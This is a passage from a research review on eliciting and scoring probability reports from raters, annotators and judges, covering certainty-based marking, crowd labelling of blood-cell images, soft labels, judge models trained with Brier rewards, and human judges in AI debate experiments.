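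Evaluators ranked the combinations of message and core sensibly, but misjudged the reporters' strategy. If many reporters say "blue" whatever they see, a wrong "blue" is weak evidence about the urn and deserves only a small penalty. Given the actual misreporting, the right assessment after a wrong "blue" was 40% when 60% of cores were blue and 44% when 80% were. Evaluators averaged 35% and 30%, so they penalized a wrong "blue" more in the 80% case than in the 60% case, when they should have penalized it less. Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave this way if they mistook accuracy for honesty.

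Some of the evaluators' numbers may themselves be distorted, because the experimenters paid them by the binarized rule. After an orange message and a blue core, the matching urn was impossible. The median evaluator gave it a probability of 1% or less, but the averages were 15% and 17%.

In a further treatment, 47 new reporters faced a computer that always acted as if their reports were true. This predictable trust made reporters more honest, but only where honesty was also the best-paid choice. Honest plans rose from 49% to about 66% when 60% of cores were blue, but stayed near a third when 80% were blue, as expected if people follow their pay. Another 48 reporters faced a computer that started out neutral and learned from experience how far to trust reporters. They behaved like those who faced people.

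### One answer and a confidence level

Universities have for years used a simpler scheme called certainty-based marking, in which a student gives one answer and a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3. At these levels, a right answer gains 1, 2 or 3 marks respectively, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, describes its use in 17 medical exams at University College London, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students.

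If a student's credence in the answer is p, the expected marks are p at level 1, 4p − 2 at level 2 and 9p − 6 at level 3. Level 2 is the best choice when p is between two thirds and 80%, and level 3 is best above 80%. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* gives these thresholds to teachers who set quizzes on the platform. The scheme is proper but not strictly proper, because it treats every credence between 80% and 100% alike.

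A student far from a threshold has a much stronger incentive to report honestly than under the quadratic rule. A student who is 50% sure expects to gain half a mark at level 1 and to lose one and a half at level 3. One who is 95% sure expects 0.95 marks at level 1 and 2.55 at level 3. This marking scheme is close to the coarse, easily explained payment that Danz and colleagues recommend, and it keeps some of the information about confidence that a single pick would lose. A rater with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would answer A at level 1, which at least records the doubt about A.

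Gardner-Medwin reports in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* that the confidence levels make exam scores statistically more reliable, which means the levels carry information about what students know. Greater reliability does not establish that students are calibrated, because a student who always claims one level too many can get a very consistent score. A test of calibration would check whether students get fewer than 67% of their level 1 answers right, 67% to 80% at level 2, and more than 80% at level 3.

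Students find their results hard to interpret because their percentage of the maximum mark is lower than their percentage of right answers. A student who gets 80% of the questions right and claims level 3 on every question receives only 40% of the maximum mark. A platform that paid raters this way would have to explain why careful work earns less than half of the advertised bonus.

Gardner-Medwin explains in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* that students can use the scheme's computer-based self-tests to practise judging their confidence before it counts. Participants in the other experiments had little such practice.

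### Months of work for the same marker

Sessions in Pittsburgh averaged 71 minutes, the Mechanical Turk study took 14 minutes, and the longest sessions with evaluators took about two and a half hours. A rater on a training project, by contrast, may judge thousands of items for the same supervisor.

The short sessions may exaggerate hedging. Danz and colleagues paid for only two of each participant's 30 reports, so one unlucky draw mattered. Over thousands of small payments, luck evens out and raters have less reason to hedge on each item. But the group that learned about the payments through feedback became less honest with experience, and more experience probably wouldn't correct this. If a rater's credence is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning from 84% to 83%. To notice that difference from winnings alone, the rater would need to report 80% on roughly 11,000 such items and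 70% on another 11,000.

A marker's habits are far easier to learn. The marker in the earlier example says A on 59% of the items where the rater thinks A is 70% likely. A rater who sees the verdicts could detect that gap after about 80 such items, perhaps within the first week, and would then have a reason other than hedging to report 0.59.

Participants in the evaluator experiment changed partners every round, so they could not learn any one person's habits. The trusting computer was the closest thing to a marker with a fixed habit, and reporters did adapt to it, but they chose between two colours rather than stating probabilities. None of the laboratory experiments scored a stated probability against the verdicts of a fallible marker whose habits participants had time to learn.

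## Field experiments with annotators and judges who report probabilities

Epping and colleagues ran their blood-cell contests on an app where people already label medical images for prizes, so the work was closer to a rater's job than the laboratory sessions were. They also trained image classifiers on the labels, which shows how much differences between the reports affect a model.

### Yes/no answers and sliders on the same cells

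The researchers randomly split the app's users into four groups and offered each group only one kind of contest; 290 people took part. Two groups said whether each image showed a blast (a cancerous cell), and two gave the likelihood of a blast on a slider. Within each pair, 20% of the scored images showed blasts for one group and 50% for the other. In every group, 20% of the unscored images, which supplied the labels, showed blasts.

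The app shuffled scored and unscored images together. After each scored image, participants saw the right answer, and the slider groups also saw a score from the binarized quadratic rule. In laboratory experiments, this score is the chance of winning a prize, but the contests ranked people on a leaderboard by average score and gave money only to the top twelve. Such a contest can reward exaggeration even though the scoring rule is proper.

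Epping and colleagues treat their answer key as correct but don't say who labelled the contest images. If the key is as reliable as the specialists' labels for the earlier set of images, the contests can't show how annotators respond when their answers are often marked wrongly.

When 20% of the scored images showed blasts, individual participants missed 35–40% of the blasts with either the yes/no form or the slider, and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the other cells. The slider did not make individuals noticeably better at spotting blasts, but it helped when the researchers combined nine people's judgements of each image. Labels made from yes/no answers missed 28% of the blasts, and labels made by averaging the slider answers missed far fewer.

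This can happen because an average reflects how sure people are. Suppose four of nine people put the likelihood of a blast at 80% and the other five put it at 40%. If they can only answer yes or no, they vote five to four against a blast. The average of their probabilities is 58%, which favours a blast.

The researchers trained the classifier on the share of yes votes rather than the majority label, so four votes out of nine became a 44% chance of a blast. Both forms of answer therefore produced soft labels, one from vote shares and the other from averaged probability reports, and the experiment doesn't measure what a developer would lose by keeping only the majority's answer. A conference abstract on similar images, *Improving machine learning model calibration using probabilistic labels*, describes a comparison between hard labels and elicited probabilities but gives no results.

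The two forms might also lead people to think differently about an image. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by collecting only probabilities and converting them to votes afterwards. Their 376 participants each rated the probability of 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. Individuals were on the right side of 50% for about 62% of the claims. With ten ratings per claim, the majority was right about 70% of the time and the average rating about 73%. The votes and averages came from the same ratings, so the extra three points must come from the confidence that the votes leave out.

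Averaging the log odds was more accurate still, at about 77% with 50 or more ratings per claim. This method gives more weight to people who are nearly certain. If three people rate a claim at 25%, 25% and 95%, a majority vote and the simple average (48%) both classify it as false, but averaging the log odds gives 56%, which classifies it as true. The method can go wrong if the person who is nearly certain is overconfident, but in this experiment it helped more than it hurt.

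These improvements are in the top answer, so a designer who only wants to know whether a claim is true can benefit from collecting probabilities, as long as several people rate each claim.

### Recalibrating people and crowds

Probability reports can also be corrected. If someone's answers of 60% turn out right only 35% of the time, a designer can treat that person's next 60% as 35%. Epping and colleagues made such corrections with this formula:

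$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

p is the reported probability of a blast, and f(p) is the corrected probability. α makes reports more or less extreme, and β shifts them all towards or away from a blast. The researchers estimated α and β from each person's answers to the scored images, then used them to correct that person's other answers.

In the slider group with 20% blasts among the scored images, this correction raised individual participants' miss rate to about 60% and lowered their false alarm rate to about 3%, but it reduced the total number of mistakes. Among 1,000 images with 200 blasts, a typical participant would have missed about 75 blasts and raised 100 false alarms before the correction, compared with 120 and 24 after it. When blasts are rare and the evidence is weak, "no blast" is usually more likely to be correct. A calibrated annotator will therefore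 miss many blasts if the cutoff is 50%, and a hospital that cares more about misses than false alarms would need a lower cutoff.

The individual corrections may also have been unreliable. Someone who judged the minimum of 200 images would have seen about 67 scored ones, including only about 13 blasts, and the researchers had to estimate two numbers from those answers.

Averaging nine people's corrected reports hardly helped, and the crowd still missed about 55% of the blasts. The averaged probabilities were much too low. In one example dataset, about three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% showed blasts.

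A simple case shows why averages of calibrated reports can be too low. Suppose blasts make up 20% of the images, and three people each notice something different that is twice as likely in a blast as in another cell. Each should say 33%, and so the average is 33%. But the three pieces of evidence together make a blast eight times as likely relative to the alternative, which raises the probability to 67%. Averaging reduces noise in the reports without adding up the evidence behind them. (If all three had noticed the same thing, 33% would have been right.)

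Epping and colleagues therefore applied the same formula a second time, to the crowd's averages. This cut the crowd's miss rate to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. In the example with 1,000 images, the crowd would miss 18 blasts instead of 56 with yes/no answers, but would raise up to 24 false alarms.

Not all of this improvement can be credited to the slider, because the researchers did not recalibrate the vote shares from the yes/no groups. If three votes out of nine usually meant a blast, for instance, a designer could treat three votes as a yes. The researchers also did not try recalibrating the crowd's averages without first correcting each person's reports, so it isn't clear that the individual corrections were needed.

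Correcting each person's reports separately worked better in the claims study than in the blood-cell contests, possibly because half of the claims were true and the researchers had far more known answers per person. Stinson and colleagues used 600 claims with known answers to estimate each person's bias and overconfidence. Correcting for these raised the accuracy of the averaged log odds on new claims from about 77% to 82% when each claim had 50 or more ratings. Applying one correction to everyone did not help, so the gain came from correcting for differences between people. The combined probabilities were still too cautious, but a second correction, estimated from 100 claims with known answers, largely fixed this.

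Another of their methods reached about 83% without any known answers. It alternates between estimating which claims are true and estimating how each person tends to rate true and false claims. If someone's ratings rarely fit these estimates, the method gives them less weight or even treats them as evidence for the opposite answer. It did worse when the researchers replaced the probabilities with votes. Because the method has to start from what the crowd believes, it can't be expected to correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares.

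The blood-cell classifiers' performance largely followed that of their labels. Epping and colleagues trained 100 image-recognition networks on each type of label and tested them against the answer key on unseen images. In the groups where 20% of the scored images were blasts, networks trained on vote shares missed 24% of the blasts. Networks trained on the raw slider averages missed significantly fewer, and those trained on the twice-corrected reports missed the fewest. For every type of label, the networks were less well calibrated than the labels they were trained on.

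The margins of error in these comparisons are too narrow for planning a new project. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly drawing nine judgements per image from the same participants and splitting the same images in different ways, so the margins reflect how much the results vary with those draws and splits, but not how much they would vary with new people or new cells.

### How the scored images changed the answers

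The mix of scored images affected participants' answers on the unscored ones. When half rather than a fifth of the scored images showed blasts, participants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms on the same unscored images. This happened with both forms.

Participants may have learned from the feedback that blasts were common. If half of the answers they saw were "blast", they could reasonably expect a blast about half the time. They would then have been honestly reporting changed credences.

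But they may also have been anticipating the answer key. Only the scored images affected the leaderboard, and participants could not tell which those were, so their best strategy was to answer every image as if it were scored. In the groups with balanced feedback, 50% of the scored images showed blasts, compared with 30% of all images. A participant who knew this and saw a completely ambiguous cell would believe there was a 30% chance it was a blast, but would score better by reporting 50%.

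The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because someone who thought the feedback was typical would also report 50%. To separate them, the organisers could tell participants how common blasts are in each set while still mixing the two sets. For the ambiguous cell, honest participants would then report 30%, and those trying to maximise their score would still report 50%.

An earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed shows that base rates can change people's answers when there is no answer key to anticipate. Students classified blood cells after being told what share were blasts, and got no feedback during the main task. When only 10% were blasts, individuals missed 51% of them. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, and larger crowds did worse than smaller ones, because a majority vote amplifies a mistake that most people make. Learning about base rates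 is therefore a plausible explanation for the contest results, but the experiment doesn't rule out anticipation of the key.

A designer can correct for a misleading base rate without knowing which explanation is right, but only if people report probabilities. If annotators fully adopt a base rate of 50% when the true rate is 20%, dividing the odds in each report by four undoes the effect. A report of 50% becomes 20%, and 80% becomes 50%. A yes/no answer can't be corrected this way because it doesn't show how close the annotator was to changing it. Epping and colleagues recommend choosing the mix of feedback deliberately and measuring performance on a separate set with a realistic share of positives.

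Feedback had no detectable effect in the claims study, which randomly assigned participants to seven forms of feedback and reward. Half of the claims were true in every condition, so the feedback did not suggest an unusual base rate. Three of the conditions also offered imaginary coins, which decreased with the distance between the rating and the truth in the first, the square of that distance in the second, and its cube in the third. A participant with a credence of 80% would earn the most coins on average by giving a rating of 100% under the first rule, 80% under the second, and about 67% under the third.

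Stinson and colleagues found no significant differences between the seven conditions in people's confidence, bias, accuracy or Brier scores. This is weak evidence about payment, because the coins were worth nothing and each condition had only about 54 people, but it does suggest that a scoring formula has little influence when the score has no consequences.

### Asking annotators to predict other people's answers

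A rater who wants to match a marker has to guess how someone else will judge the item. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, asked annotators to make such guesses in the hope of reducing political bias in labels. They recruited 1,590 US Democrats and Republicans to judge whether statements on topics such as abortion and gun control counted as arguments. Annotators were supposed to apply a definition whether or not they agreed with the statement, but they still tended to count statements from their own side as arguments more readily.

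In the first experiment, 1,260 people rated each statement from 0 (definitely not an argument) to 1 (definitely an argument). They then gave an interval they expected to contain the average rating from a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. For statements that favoured the Democratic position, the two parties' median ratings differed by 0.15, while the midpoints of their predicted intervals differed by 0.02. For statements that favoured the Republican position, the differences were 0.14 and 0.01.

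The gap would also disappear if everyone predicted 0.5, so a smaller gap does not show that the predictions are accurate. The second experiment therefore asked 330 people to predict each party's average separately. They moved the two predictions in opposite directions, which suggests that they were thinking about the groups and not just choosing the middle of the scale. But they exaggerated the differences, particularly by expecting Republicans to be harsher on Democratic statements than they actually were. In the first experiment, Democratic statements had an average rating of about 0.67, while the predictions averaged about 0.58.

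Predictions were still more accurate with few annotators, because they varied much less than people's own ratings. With fewer than 19 annotators per statement, the average prediction was typically closer to the whole group's average rating than the average of a sample of direct ratings was. If all the annotators came from one party, this advantage lasted up to about 40 annotators. A project with three annotators per item could therefore estimate the group's view better by asking for predictions, although collecting more of them would not remove the shared exaggeration.

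Half of the people in the first experiment could earn a bonus for their predictions. They got nothing if the true average fell outside their interval. If it fell inside, they got more for a narrower interval. The bonus had no clear effect on the predictions. Since people reported intervals for an average, the experiment doesn't show how a bonus would affect reports of a full distribution over possible verdicts.

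The exaggeration also matters for schemes that pay raters to match a marker. Raters who know the marker's politics may correctly guess which way the marker leans but overstate how far. Their reports would then be poor forecasts of the marker's verdict as well as poor evidence about the item. Jakobsen and colleagues did not test this, because nobody's payment depended on a single marker's verdict.

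### What a distribution costs in time

Collins and colleagues collected about six detailed reports for each of 1,000 small photographs, most of them hard to identify. In each report, an annotator gave up to two answers with their probabilities and listed any labels they had ruled out. The researchers compared the results with an existing dataset in which about 51 people had each picked one label per image.

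The model trained on six detailed reports per image predicted the vote distributions on other images about as well as the one trained on 51 votes per image. Their log-score losses (lower is better) were 1.37 and 1.33, compared with 2.03 for a model trained on ordinary hard labels. Training on one randomly chosen annotator's report at a time lowered the first two losses to 1.28 and 1.29. All of these differences came from changing 900 training labels, since the other 6,100 images kept their hard labels.

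The detailed form is about eight times as efficient as single votes per annotator, but less efficient per second of annotator time. A detailed report took a median of 32 seconds and a single pick took about 1.8, so six detailed reports took 192 seconds per image, while 51 votes took about 92. Collins and colleagues conclude that the advantage of their labels is unclear once time is taken into account. The detailed form makes more sense when suitable annotators are scarce, as with medical specialists, than when a platform can easily recruit more people.

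A shorter form might keep most of the benefit. The researchers estimated how long shorter forms would take by assuming that each of the five entries took the same time, then retrained the models with some of the information removed.

| Information from each of six annotators | Estimated time per image | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer and its probability | 77 seconds | 1.32 |
| Top two answers, no probabilities | 77 seconds | 1.30 |
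| Top two answers with probabilities | 154 seconds | 1.29 |
| Top two with probabilities, and labels ruled out | 192 seconds | 1.28 |

The margins of error were between 0.06 and 0.10, so these losses are too close to rank the forms. Collins and colleagues conclude from a wider set of measures that the probabilities improve training, but much of the gain seems to come from naming a second answer. This fits their finding that annotators put the dataset's official label first about 84% of the time and among their top two about 92% of the time, which means the second answer matched the label in about half of the cases where the first didn't.

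The study did not test how to reward such reports. Annotators earned $8 an hour, or up to $9 with a bonus, and the researchers did not compare different payments. Asking annotators to consider how 100 other workers would respond may also have improved the labels' results in the main comparison, where the target was a vote distribution.

### Judges who report credences in debates

In debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, two expert debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less decides between them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested it with reading questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each of the two answers.

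The judge could stop at any point or continue at a small cost. The score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This is the log score with a charge for time, so it rewards the judge's whole distribution. The researchers ranked judges by their average score on a leaderboard but paid them by the hour whatever they scored.

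Each debater's reward was also based on the judge's credence, as the logarithm of the final probability that the judge gave to the debater's side. Moving the judge from 60% to 90% therefore gained a debater about 0.58 points, whereas a reward for winning the verdict would have stayed the same because the judge's top answer did not change.

The formula also penalizes debaters heavily for losing badly. If a debater has an even chance of leaving the judge at 90% or 10%, the average score is −1.74. A judge who stays at 50% gives the debater −1. Debaters who are unsure of winning therefore have a reason to keep the judge undecided, which they would not have if they were rewarded only for winning. Michael and colleagues tried only this reward for the debaters, so their data can't show whether anyone acted on this incentive.

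The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to one expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. The experts were people in some sessions and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in others, but the judges were always human.

| Session | Judges' accuracy | Average score | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
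| Consultancy with a person | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Debate between AI systems | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| Consultancy with an AI system | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

A judge who reports 50% at the start and ends the session at once scores −1. The average score was lower than that in every setting except debate between people, even though judges chose the right answer at least 74% of the time. Three of the four kinds of session were therefore worse than not listening at all by the score judges were asked to maximise, though all four appear to help if only top answers are counted.

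Part of the loss came from the penalty for extra rounds, but the log score also heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Without the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is right 74% of the time averages −0.83 by always reporting 74%, but −1.18 by always reporting 95%. Even in debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

These judges had unusually good conditions for learning to be calibrated. They saw the right answer after every debate, and before they finished, the screen showed what they would score under either outcome. In the laboratory, the reports of people who saw such details moved towards 50%, whereas the most confident judges here erred towards certainty. The tasks and scoring rules differed, and the judges were competing for places on a leaderboard, so comparing the two results doesn't show what caused the difference.

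Michael and colleagues told judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. The debaters, who had read the stories, later described the marked answer as ambiguous in about 10% of cases and leaned towards calling it wrong in about 3%. On those questions, a judge with a good score has predicted the writer's choice, which may differ from the best reading of the story. They scored every judge in the same way, against the same kind of key, so the experiment doesn't compare rewarding credences with rewarding verdicts.

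The judges in that experiment had no strong opinions about the stories beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose claims about COVID-19 so that judges would already have strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the subject and 34 sceptics. Each judge called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant.

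After debate, the judges were right 70% of the time, up from 63%. After consultancy, they were right 60% of the time, slightly less often than before. The advantage of debate was about 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was about 5 points and could have been due to chance. The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage of 4–10%.

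The Brier scores were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. In the common version for two answers, which squares the error in just one probability, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. By that standard, judges did slightly better after debate than if they had always said 50%, and worse after consultancy. Among people with mainstream views who started and finished with the wrong answer, consultancy raised confidence by 20 points on average, compared with about 10 for debate.

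The debaters in this study were copies of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, instructed to argue for a side. The main text doesn't describe rewarding them based on the judge's credence or verdict, or using a scoring rule for the judges. The results are therefore evidence about how debate affects the confidence judges state, but not about what happens when debaters or judges are rewarded based on that confidence.

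The confidence ratings may not be credences. Rahman and colleagues classify initial ratings below 40 as low confidence in the chosen answer. But someone who thinks "true" has only a 30% chance of being right should answer "false", so some judges probably used the scale to express how strongly they felt. If a judge gives the right answer with a rating of 30, it counts under the Brier score as a forecast that the answer was probably wrong. The form in the claims study avoided this problem by using one scale from certainly false to certainly true.

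## Training judge models on rater distributions or on majority labels

When raters split 60/40 in favour of A, a judge model that gives A a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.95 have the same top answer, but 0.6 is much closer to the votes. Soft labels could therefore help a judge model match people's votes better or choose the right top answer more often. Ordinary accuracy measures only the top answers. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that evaluation should go beyond accuracy, and describes soft measures that compare a model's whole distribution with the votes.

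### A judge that states a probability

Li and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained their judges, which state the probability that a rater would prefer response B to response A, by spending 50,000 votes in each of two ways. For supervised training, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts and trained the model to write the average, so seven votes out of ten for B became the text "0.7". For reinforcement learning, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 prompts and rewarded the model according to its stated probability p and the vote y, which is 1 for B and 0 for A. The Brier reward is

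$$1-(p-y)^2$$

This reward is strictly proper, so the model can learn vote shares from only one vote per prompt. Li and colleagues also tried a log reward, bounded so that a confident mistake could not receive an infinite penalty. The loss in supervised training instead depends on reproducing the target text, so it gives 0.6 no credit for being closer than 0.1 to a target of 0.7.

The researchers tested the judges on 1,000 other prompts with ten votes each. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google:

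| Judge | Squared error against vote shares | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, read from its logits | 0.1162 | 80.7% |
| Untrained, with temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 80.7% |
| Supervised, ten-vote averages | 0.0972 | 83.1% |
| Log reward, single votes | 0.0934 | 85.5% |
| Brier reward, single votes | 0.0764 | 87.1% |

Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for its next word, here "A" or "B". Temperature scaling divides them all by one number, chosen on separate data. A number above 1 moves every probability towards 50% but never changes which answer is more probable, so the first two rows have the same agreement.

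This one-number correction had a lower squared error than the supervised judge. It also achieved about 80% of the reduction in squared error that training with the Brier reward did, or about 70% with the other base model, Qwen-2.5-7B. So most of the better match to votes was available without retraining. The top answers improved only with retraining, where the Brier reward raised agreement by about 6 points with Gemma and 12 with Qwen.

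Even the best judge had a squared error of 0.0764, which corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points from the vote share. Some of that is sampling noise, since the share among ten votes can easily be 10 or 15 points away from the share in the whole population. But in one published example, seven of ten votes favoured one description of a sea anemone, and the judge trained with the Brier reward gave it 99%.

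The scaled Gemma judge had a slightly lower expected calibration error than the one trained with the Brier reward (0.083 against 0.088). But Li and colleagues computed this error against majority labels, which penalises a judge for reporting a split vote accurately. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) also points out this problem.

### The missing control

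The main results and appendices include no judge trained on majority labels, and none that earned 1 for naming the rater's choice and 0 otherwise. The gain in agreement could therefore come from any kind of training on 50,000 votes. The 0/1 reward would be easy to test on the same single votes. If the votes are random draws, the best pick under that reward is the majority's choice, as it is under the Brier reward, so this test would show whether rewarding probabilities helps a model find that choice sooner.

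The closest control is in an appendix, where Li and colleagues report training Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts that had ten votes each. This version did better than the untrained model but worse than the version trained on 50,000 single votes, which suggests that more varied prompts matter more than cleaner labels. Both versions were rewarded for their probabilities, so the comparison can't show how rewarding only the top answer would affect the judge.

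Another problem is that the votes came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was instructed to cast each vote as a particular kind of person, such as a safety advocate or someone who likes short answers, and 40% of the time it played an "everyday user". The disagreement in the training data and in the main test is therefore between one model's answers to different prompts.

Li and colleagues tested their judges against human labels on 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three people. Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 65% for JudgeLM-7B and 59% for PandaLM-7B, two existing judge models. PandaLM-7B was trained on discrete verdicts, but its base model and training data were also different, so it is a weak substitute for the missing control. The new judge and JudgeLM-7B had almost the same F1 score (0.622 and 0.619), which here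 gives equal weight to "A is better", "B is better" and "tie".

Those scores all concern top answers. The only test that compared probabilities with human votes used an average over 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot responses. People preferred the older of two Gemma models 43% of the time, and the closest prediction was 37%. A judge could get this average right and still be wrong about which comparisons people disagree on.

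Two of the paper's other claims also need a control. Training made the judges much less sensitive to the order of the responses. With Qwen, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped rose from 65% to 90%. But the training data included every pair in both orders, which would probably help a judge trained on majority labels too. Li and colleagues also report that their judges still do well on questions with verifiable answers, such as maths and coding, but they give no score for either base model before training.

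### Soft and majority labels on the same images

Collecting several votes per item also corrects wrong labels, which can make soft labels look better than they are. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They trained small neural networks to recognise digits, using the dataset's original labels, new majority labels or new soft labels. The new majority and soft labels came from the same people, so any difference between the networks trained on them comes from using soft labels.

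The researchers recruited 480 people, and about six of them judged each image. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the image showed each of the ten digits. In the main version, an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes", and the researchers averaged the resulting distributions across raters. The soft labels therefore mix each rater's doubt with disagreement between raters. One set of images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the other consisted of deliberately ambiguous artificial digits.

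These are the results for LeNet, the most capable of the three networks, on images where the annotators disagreed:

| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MNIST | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy, ambiguous digits | 60.7% | 65.1% |
| Divergence from people's labels, MNIST | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Divergence from people's labels, ambiguous digits | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Divergence means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which a misreport raises the expected log loss. Soft labels cut it by roughly half or more and raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Across all three networks, accuracy on disputed images rose by 1 to 5 points for MNIST and 4 to 6 points for the ambiguous digits. For MNIST, the gain clearly exceeded the variation between training runs only in the two more capable networks.

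The experiment supports both claims, but the evidence for a better match to people's judgements is much stronger. Pavlovic and colleagues describe soft labels mainly as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting its training labels too closely. In practice, soft labels lower the model's confidence, especially where people disagree. On disputed ambiguous digits, LeNet gave the majority's answer an average probability of 73% after training on majority labels and 61% after training on soft ones. On undisputed digits, the average fell only from 92% to 89%.

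For undisputed images in the ambiguous collection, training on people's soft labels raised accuracy by 16 to 20 points over training on the collection's own labels. Only 4 to 7 of those points came from the labels being soft. The rest came from replacing labels that people thought were wrong.

Those original labels were distributions produced by a model. On disputed images, a LeNet trained on people's majority labels predicted the spread of people's judgements better than one trained on the model's distributions, with a divergence of 0.91 compared with 1.61. This result is relevant to using Gemini as a rater. Gemini's votes may be much closer to people's than the older digit generator's labels were, but Li and colleagues don't compare Gemini's votes with people's on the same items.

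Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that the results for digits carry over to language. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, testing 14 training methods on six datasets. They found that training on soft labels or on each annotator's separate label performed best across their measures, which included ordinary accuracy and F1 as well as several comparisons with the vote distribution. This supports both claims in general terms, but an overall ranking doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy on any particular dataset. The result also fits the theory that soft labels and individual votes teach a model the same distribution.

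One of their measures, soft accuracy, takes the smaller of the vote share and the model's probability for each answer, then adds these up. If people split 50/30/20 and the model says 70/20/10, the soft accuracy is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. A model that is certain of the leading answer scores 0.5. Kurniawan and colleagues also tried training models to maximise measures of this kind, but the results were worse than with ordinary training on soft labels. Soft accuracy would be a particularly bad reward if it were computed on single votes. It would then equal the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is the linear reward that a model maximises by putting all its probability on the most likely answer.

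Smaller comparisons agree more on whether soft labels help a model match people's judgements than on whether they improve its top answer. In *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024), models trained on soft labels for images matched the vote distribution better than a model trained on hard labels in almost every comparison, and one of them was also more accurate. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) found that soft labels brought a model closer to an expert's judgement of a manuscript's regional style. The distance fell from 0.290 with hard labels to about 0.19 or 0.20, although one of two repeat comparisons was not statistically significant. Soft labels did no better on the top answer than label smoothing, which spreads a fixed 10% of each label's probability across all the answers. The two methods named the right style 65% and 66% of the time.

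### Correcting confidence after training

If soft labels mainly restrain a model's confidence, a developer might train on majority labels and correct the confidence afterwards. But the correction also has to be fitted to labels, and fitting it to majority labels can make calibration worse. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* shows this with artificial data in which people always agree about two clusters of items and split 70/30 on a third. The majority label for the third cluster never varies, so temperature scaling fitted to majority labels makes the model more confident. Its calibration error against individual votes rose from 6.3% to 9.6%, but a developer who checked only against majority labels would see the error fall from 3.3% to 1.1%.

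Tao and colleagues then recalibrated existing models on real votes. One dataset had about 51 votes on each small photograph, and the other had 100 votes on each pair of sentences about whether one implies the other. This table gives the calibration error against randomly drawn votes for one model of each kind.

| Labels used to choose the temperature | Photographs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
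| No recalibration | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Majority labels | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| One random vote per item | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Full vote distribution | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Majority labels, softened | 1.6% | 4.2% |

A single random vote per item worked as well as the full distribution, here and in six other combinations of model and dataset, although four of those used simulated annotators. Majority labels still did worse than votes when used to fit a more flexible correction with many parameters. On the sentence pairs, this correction left an error of 11.6% when fitted to majority labels and 2.6% when fitted to votes.

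The method in the last row uses no information about disagreement. If a model gives the majority label an average probability of 80%, the method spreads the other 20% evenly over all the answers and uses the result as a soft label. This works when the model's average uncertainty happens to be close to people's. In one test on skin images with simulated annotators, it reduced the error only from 17.0% to 15.5%, while using the vote distribution reduced it to 7.1%.

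Every row of the table uses temperature scaling, so the top answers are the same in every row. The experiment supports only the claim about matching votes.

Majority labels did better in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), which studied ratings of how severe cyberbullying comments were. A model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.294 against the annotators' distributions. Recalibrating the model without retraining it lowered the score to 0.164 with majority labels alone and to 0.144 with the annotators' distributions. Majority labels therefore gave almost 90% of the improvement that the distributions gave.

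These findings conflict less than they seem to. On the sentence pairs, too, recalibration with majority labels achieved about 70% of the improvement available from the full votes, but on the photographs it achieved only about 20%. The photograph classifier names the majority's answer 97% of the time, so recalibrating it with majority labels makes it almost certain even about photographs that people disagree about. On harder tasks, a model often misses the majority's answer, so recalibration lowers its confidence, which happens to bring it closer to the vote shares. If this explanation is right, developers most need individual votes when their judge model is already good at predicting majorities.

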